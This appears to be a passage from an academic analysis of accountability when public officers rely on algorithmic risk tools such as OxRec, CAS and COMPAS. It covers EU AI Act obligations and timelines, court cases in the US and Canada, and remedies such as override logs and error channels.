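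Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is short when someone may challenge a decision a year later. The logs record what the system did, so an authority that wants to know why an officer followed or rejected a score needs separate notes.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer for an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the article covers many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR misses. The deployer must give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An officer might write that OxRec rated a man as high risk and that she gave the rating considerable weight, but be unable to say why he received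 it. Courts will have to decide whether such an explanation meets the requirement.

The Act also bans some uses, including predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them. The Inspectorate noted that OxRec meets this description at first sight, but classed it as high-risk instead of prohibited because the probation officer's final assessment does not rest on profiling alone. The tool's legality therefore depends on the officer's own judgment, which the training podcast had compared to a coin toss.

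The high-risk category would be little help to the Dutch intelligence officers who wanted to know why a square was red. The Annex III entry on offending concerns the risk posed by a person, but CAS scored places. A similar system for predicting burglaries would probably fall outside that entry, even if officers then looked up suspects for the red squares.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of them shortly before then. In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators explained that technical standards and national supervision were not ready in time. The dates are now as follows:

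| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| Since February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime solely by profiling, and a duty to improve staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
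| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI components of certain large EU databases |

The National Law Review confirms that law enforcement systems are among the systems postponed to December 2027. The original Act already included the 2030 date for public authorities, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows it alongside the amended dates.

The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a system counts as older if the supplier lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before the duties began. A police force that started using a new risk tool in November 2027 would therefore seem to have until August 2030 to comply. If the tool first went on the market in January 2028, the duties would apply immediately.

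A significant change to the design ends this grace period early, which gives authorities a reason to leave old models unchanged. The Inspectorate recommended retraining OxRec periodically. New weights calculated from Dutch data might well count as a significant change, though correcting a programming error presumably would not.

It is also uncertain when people can start to use Article 86. The amendment delayed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the delayed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

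The amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened the general duty to train staff (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Organisations previously had to make their best efforts to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An authority that sent officers a leaflet could more easily claim to have complied, at least until Article 26 begins to require trained overseers for high-risk systems.

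Data protection law applies in the meantime, and the Inspectorate found that the probation services had not followed it. They should have assessed the privacy risks of OxRec and the three tools for sexual offences before using them. They had assessed the privacy risks of their advisory work as a whole, but that assessment did not mention the algorithms.

### Whether OxRec is an AI system

All of this assumes that OxRec is an AI system, which the probation services deny. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce output such as predictions.

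The probation services argued that OxRec does not continuously learn. That is true, but under the AI Act's definition a system "may" adapt and does not have to. The Dutch law journal article *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* points out that most machine-learning systems now in use do not learn from new cases either.

The harder question is whether OxRec infers anything. Even a pocket calculator turns input into output, so the Act's preamble requires more than basic data processing. The Inspectorate argued that OxRec meets this requirement because a statistical method derived its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later offences were known. On this view, OxRec is supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from cases with known outcomes.

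According to the journal article, this argument is persuasive at first sight but faces two objections. The European Commission's guidelines exclude very simple predictions, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines many characteristics, so this exception does not seem to apply.

The other objection to treating OxRec as AI is that people chose its variables and decided how to combine them, so the method only calculates the weights. A neural network can learn from data that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. But computer scientists call naive Bayes, a method often used in spam filters, machine learning, even though it also only estimates weights within a fixed structure. The label seems to depend partly on who uses the method and why. OxRec is meant to predict what individuals will do, which counts in favour of treating it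 as AI.

The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, but they are not binding. A narrower reading that excludes both classical statistics and simple machine learning is also defensible, and the CJEU has the final say. The chair of the Dutch data protection authority has publicly called OxRec an AI system. Under a draft law, that authority would supervise high-risk uses, so its view could matter before any case reaches the CJEU.

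The Inspectorate took the opposite view of STATIC-99R and the two other tools for sexual offences, because people had devised their scoring rules. According to the journal article, this distinction is doubtful, because those tools also draw on statistical research and the exception for human-made rules seems to be meant for tasks like filtering a customer database. Some risk tools can also be completed on paper, in which case they are not "machine-based", so the Act could apply to a calculation only when it is done on a computer.

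A broad definition could extend the Act to ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could exclude a formula that affects whether someone goes to prison. Neither definition depends on what the officer can see. The dispute does not arise under Article 22 of the GDPR because it covers automated processing of personal data by any method.

### Courts and lawmakers outside the EU

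American law has allowed more secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner would not reveal how it weighted its factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly on the grounds that Loomis could check the information used to score him, which came from public records and his own answers. This argument is weak because a faulty tool can produce wrong results from correct information, as OxRec did.

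The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classified minority offenders. The warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only courts in Wisconsin.

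In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of Canada's Supreme Court held that the prison service had broken the law by using five psychological and risk assessment tools for years without investigating known concerns about them. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, had objected that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate, and the majority held that this information included test scores.

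The Court declared that the service had breached its duty, without requiring Ewert to prove that his own scores were wrong. It did not order the service to stop using the tools. Ewert lost his constitutional claims, partly because he had not shown that the tools were actually less accurate for Indigenous prisoners. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General found that the service still placed disproportionate numbers of Indigenous and Black prisoners in higher security. The service used a different scale for these placements, and staff frequently overrode it.

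One of the tools Ewert challenged, the Static-99, is almost identical to the STATIC-99R that Dutch probation officers use. An officer can apply the reasoning in *Ewert* without understanding a formula. She can ask whether anyone has tested the tool on people like the man she is assessing, and her employer should be able to answer. The Inspectorate knew of no test of STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on Dutch offenders.

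The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined and lets ministers add detail by regulation.

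These rules are more permissive than the EU's. Organisations may automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and similar rules apply to the police.

These safeguards would have done little to help the girls left off Bristol's list of children at risk. The law gives people rights when someone takes a significant decision about them, but a social worker who never opened a girl's file because the model had not listed her might not have taken any decision the girl could contest.

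## Who can be held to account when officers repeat or replace an algorithm's output

An officer who cannot question a score may repeat it, override it on the record, or replace it with her own judgment without saying so. Her choice affects who can explain the decision to what Bovens calls a forum, such as a manager or a court, and whether the forum knows whom to ask.

### Repeating a rating

Suppose the hypothetical probation officer passes along the 23-year-old man's high rating without comment. The people at the meeting order him to attend weekly appointments during working hours. He loses his job, and his lawyer complains.

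The officer, the chair who accepted the rating, the directors who made the tool compulsory and the developers who chose its weights all contributed to the decision, and the man bears most of the consequences. The lawyer, the officer's manager and perhaps a court can question her. She can say which facts she entered and show that she followed the procedure, but she can't explain why those facts amount to a high risk, and the people who could explain it aren't there to be asked.

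It would still be fair to ask her about the file. If it showed he was in hospital when he missed his appointments, she could have found that out without understanding the model.

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a test for autonomous weapons that also fits this case. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, people must be able to trace a system's behaviour to someone who understood the system and could influence it. The officer who could influence the decision did not understand the rating, and the developers who understood the model had no say in this man's case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the test to a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and finds that no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for a refusal of food.

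### Overriding a rating and recording why

Suppose she recommends ordinary supervision and writes down the hospital dates as her reason. She has made the judgment herself, and the chair can check her reason against the hospital's letters. If a supervisor has to approve the override, he shares the responsibility and has a chance to question her.

However, an officer risks more blame for overriding the tool than for repeating its ratings. Suppose she overrides ten high ratings and is right about eight of the men. The other two reoffend, and both files show that she overrode the tool. Nobody reviews the eight correct overrides. If she had repeated all ten ratings, eight men would have had needless supervision and hardly anyone would have noticed. Albright thinks following a recommendation protected Kentucky's judges from blame in the same way. A manager could reduce the imbalance by reviewing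 all ten overrides together instead of only the two that went wrong.

### Replacing a prediction without saying so

At the Dutch police station, managers believed that the intelligence officers' advice came from CAS when it no longer did. The officers had read the underlying reports and could have explained their advice. But the managers sent out the patrols, and if a mayor or a court had asked them why, they would have given a false explanation in good faith. The mayor or court would then have questioned the data scientists about a forecast that had played no part in the decision.

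The officers should answer for the content of their advice. Their head of department told them to keep their choices from the managers, so he is more responsible than they are for the concealment. The managers never asked about sources, and the data scientists left the officers with predictions they could not explain. The suspects whose photographs the officers added to their slides had no way of knowing that anyone had linked them to a forecast, so this division of responsibility would have been little help to them.

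### How opacity weakens each step of accountability

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, follows Bovens in dividing accountability into information, explanation and consequences, and argues that opacity damages all three.

Whoever holds officers to account needs to know what happened. An authority that buys a secret tool depends on the supplier to report faults honestly, which could lose the supplier money and reputation. With COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case, journalists at ProPublica had to compare people's scores with their later offences to discover that the errors differed by race. The supplier disputed their standard of fairness and kept its code secret.

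The explanation has to cover how the tool produced its output and what the officer did with it. It should also cover the choices the designers made on behalf of everyone else. A designer who lowers the cut-off for "high risk" decides that missing a dangerous person is worse than supervising a harmless one. Busuioc considers such choices political, but they are hard to debate if only the designers know about them.

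Consequences depend on the other two steps. A person who can't find out why a decision went against him will struggle to contest it or get it corrected. Busuioc calls such challenges "fire alarms" and points out that without them a faulty tool gets no corrective feedback. An officer who replaces a tool's output without reporting it also withholds feedback, and she is one of the few people who could notice that something is wrong.

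Busuioc does not excuse officials on these grounds. Managers are responsible for buying tools that their staff can explain, and officers who rely on a tool should understand broadly how it works and how it can fail. Officers will find this hard if managers buy tools that staff cannot explain.

She also wants public bodies to prefer models that people can interpret, and cites research in which models with two or three variables predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. Using such models would remove one excuse for secrecy. But CAS and OxRec were both fairly simple models, and officers still couldn't see what had produced a particular score. An authority therefore has to choose an interpretable model and also show officers what produced each score.

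### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Within two weeks, the front page of the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,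 but she objects to treating their mistakes separately from the control room's design and from the managers who had put off repairs.

She sees a similar mismatch in American aviation law, which makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft even though software controls most of the flight. The rule that an officer takes the final decision can create the same mismatch when the officer uses a risk score.

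*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) recounts how Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. Although the police chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, he blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

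At that rate, only one match in 25 is right. The detective deserved some of the blame for treating a match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. But the chief had chosen to give detectives a system he knew was nearly always wrong, and he was in a much better position to prevent the next mistake.

Operators do not always take the blame. Elish cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Technicians had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced them to the software. The manufacturer was blamed. OxRec resembles this case, although its faults came to light through an inspection instead of a scandal. The inspectors criticised the probation services' organisation and software tests more than the staff.

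This suggests that officers are most likely to be blamed right after a single shocking event, such as a murder by someone an officer rated as low risk, when reporters have her name and nobody has examined the tool. Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, so her cases cannot show how a court or disciplinary panel would divide responsibility. They also come from industry and transport, where operators often have only seconds or minutes to act. A probation officer with a week to read a file has more control than a pilot in a stalling plane, so it is reasonable to expect more of her.

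### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green thinks policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms help authorities shift blame. He examined 41 of them, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. Police in London who monitored live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. He also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation" to identify a problem with the assignment itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

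Green concludes that oversight rules make matters worse by making poor tools seem safe. Leaders can praise an algorithm's accuracy when they introduce it and point to the officer's discretion when someone criticises it. The Austrian employment service called its algorithm for assessing job seekers objective and precise, but also a mere "second opinion". The Dutch justice ministry similarly described OxRec as a "mirror". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) agree with Green and recommend asking what effect the "human in the loop" has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

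Green finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores for improving sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If scores can't change any sentence, there is no reason to show them to judges.

He would instead make agencies justify a tool before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights, and show how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would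 test this in experiments, first with lay people and then with its own practitioners, and plan how to monitor the tool afterwards.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report before anyone used the tool. Green bases this proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The example shows that a city can adopt such a rule, but Green doesn't describe the results, so it isn't evidence that the rule leads to better choices.

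### Evidence that officers can catch errors

Allegheny County's call screeners are a counterexample, since they often acted on the family's history when the displayed score was wrong. Green concedes that they overrode many errors, but also cites a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. Both findings can be true, because the screeners had correct records to consult.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines when oversight works, grouping the conditions into the technical design of the system, the overseer and the overseer's working environment. Those conditions were poor for Dutch probation officers, so their failure to notice OxRec's faults is weak evidence about what officers could do under better conditions.

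The irony that Bainbridge described is also less of an obstacle when an officer knows something that the tool does not. In an invented set of 100 cases, the tool is right in 80 and the officer alone would be right in 70. Ten of the files contain a fact that the tool doesn't use, such as a hospital stay. In those ten, the tool is right three times and the officer nine. If she overrides the tool only in those ten, 86 of the final decisions are right, 77 from the tool and nine from her. She predicts worse than the tool overall but still improves on its results, provided that she recognises the ten cases and accepts the tool's output in the other 90.

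Many officers will not manage this, and the experiments on overreliance give little reason to assume otherwise. On this evidence, an agency shouldn't count on an officer's review until it has tested that review, which is also the default Green proposes. The experiments do not show that people cannot oversee algorithms.

A tool approved before use can still go wrong later, or in a part that nobody tested. A committee that read the Dutch test of OxRec's published model would have learned nothing about the swapped formulas in the probation services' software. Bristol's exploitation model got worse when it lost the council's data. Green's monitoring plan would have to include repeated checks of the software in use as well as of how staff respond to it.

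Part of his argument holds even if officers are good at catching mistakes. Allegheny County states in its own documents that the tool has few if any unintended harmful effects because workers are willing to use their discretion. When screeners make up for a wrong score, the county can present their work as a reason to keep the tool, and its leaders have less to explain. Better screeners also would not settle an objection to a tool's purpose, such as the view that police should not use facial recognition at all.

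### Does substitution restore accountability?

One argument for letting officers replace an algorithm's output is that an officer who builds her own case can give reasons for it. If a manager had told the Dutch intelligence officers that a pattern they relied on came from two unusual nights, they could have checked and changed their advice. They could not have checked the algorithm's reasons for a red square in the same way.

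A reason that people can follow may still be a bad reason, however, and nobody tested the officers' predictions against later crimes.

Officers who replace an algorithm's output can also bring back information that their organisation left out on purpose, as when the Dutch intelligence officers added suspects by name. A probation officer who replaces an OxRec rating may likewise have a man's migration background in mind without writing it down. An auditor can search a model for a forbidden variable, or for variables that stand in for it, but cannot search an unrecorded judgment in this way.

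When officers silently replace a tool's output with their own choices, they hide its failure from the people who could fix or withdraw it. Suppose a forecasting tool's recommended areas contain 10 per cent of the following week's burglaries, and areas of the same size chosen by officers contain 20 per cent. If half of all stations secretly use the officers' choices, and all stations have similar numbers of burglaries, an evaluator will find 15 per cent and credit it to the tool. If the figures are reversed, the evaluator will again find 15 per cent, and the tool will look worse than it is. The police therefore cannot tell from the result which method to keep.

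The Dutch officers had first tried to report problems, and the data scientists had dismissed their reports. That makes it easier to forgive the officers for replacing the algorithm's output, but doing so left other stations with the same predictions and unanswered questions.

Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) argue in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that a legitimate system gives the public both a rational basis for trust and a real ability to exercise distrust. Officers undermine both when they silently replace the output of CAS, because citizens who trust or criticise the model are then judging something that no longer affects their street.

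Substitution therefore lets an officer explain a decision, but accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a forum that knows whom to ask. If the intelligence officers had written "our own analysis, CAS not used" on the slide, the managers could have questioned them and the data scientists would have learned that a station had given up on the predictions. Most of the reasons for substitution would still have applied after this disclosure. The advice would still have needed testing, and the police would still have had to decide whether officers could add suspects.

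### Remedies and what is known about them

A log could show whether an officer repeated, overrode or replaced an output. It would need to record the view she held before seeing the output, the output itself and the software version, the records she consulted, and her final decision with a short reason. If she first favoured ordinary supervision, saw a high rating and then chose close supervision, a reviewer could ask what changed her mind. The software could record which documents she opened, though not whether she read them.

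The Dutch probation services tried part of this by requiring officers to give reasons when they departed from OxRec, yet the faults went unnoticed for years. Such reasons can help explain a single case, but they won't reveal a pattern unless someone analyses them together.

In Allegheny County, overrides of the "mandatory" label remained common even though each one needed a supervisor's approval. It is harder to tell whether this requirement improved the overrides, because the county introduced it together with the label, and researchers cannot tell how many justified overrides it discouraged. In 2022, Green listed written reasons and supervisors' approval among the measures that still needed evaluation.

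If officers must give reasons only when they depart from a tool, agreeing with it becomes the easier choice. An agency could avoid this by also requiring reasons in a random sample of cases where officers agree. It would need to persuade staff that the log of their reasons is not mainly a way of watching them. Otherwise they may record whatever protects them, as the American caseworkers did when they chose a child's score first and then picked answers to match.

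A list of what each fact contributed to a score would let an officer answer at least part of the chair's question. In experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to accept wrong advice, and Green cites this as a reason not to rely on explanations. But if the agency keeps the list, it may still help a lawyer or a court find a wrong entry a year later, even if it didn't improve the officer's decision. Experiments that measure only the accuracy of decisions would not detect this benefit.

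An error channel would let officers report suspicious outputs and require someone to reply. The intelligence officers already had an informal version, since they could email the data scientists and did get replies, so a duty to reply would have changed little by itself. Whoever replies would also have to explain what was checked and what was found, and an officer who finds the reply unsatisfactory should be able to take it to a person who did not build the tool. If several stations had reported implausible burglary times, that person could have asked for a test of both ways of calculating them. The CAS study cannot show whether the data scientists would have acted on the result.

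Published performance figures let outsiders judge a tool without seeing its code, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. The figures should cover the people a tool misses as well as those it wrongly flags, because social workers in Bristol were worried about the missing names. Avon and Somerset Police had years of performance scores for their models, but the scores reached an auditing firm only through journalists. Measuring performance is of limited use if nobody outside the team has to respond to the results.

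The British government launched a more general scheme in 2021, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies fill in a template with a short plain description of a tool and a more technical section, and the government publishes the result. West Midlands Police, and Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, took part in pilots. Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from companies for *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (2023). The interviews took place in early 2022, when the scheme was voluntary. Interviewees discussed benefits that included learning from other forces and wasting less money. Some also feared that the reports would become an administrative burden or make people overestimate the dangers, and one expected some forces to claim exemptions more readily than others.

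These are expectations, not results. The interviewees volunteered, so they may have been unusually favourable to transparency, and not all of them had filled in the template. Zilka and colleagues call for research on whether the reports meet readers' needs and lead to better police technology.

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes direct accountability to the public, through openness to everyone, from indirect accountability, through openness to auditors. Indirect accountability suits tools whose details the police want to keep from criminals, and questions that few citizens could investigate. For example, OxRec's formulas had been public for years, but inspectors with access to the source code found the faults.

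Someone also needs the authority to suspend a tool. The directors of the Dutch probation services had that authority, but they needed seven months to arrange for staff to work without OxRec. An agency could prepare by naming one person who can stop the tool, specifying when that person must do so (for example, when a recalculation of test cases fails), and keeping a fallback ready. If probation staff had already practised using the fallback, the directors could probably have paused OxRec within weeks.
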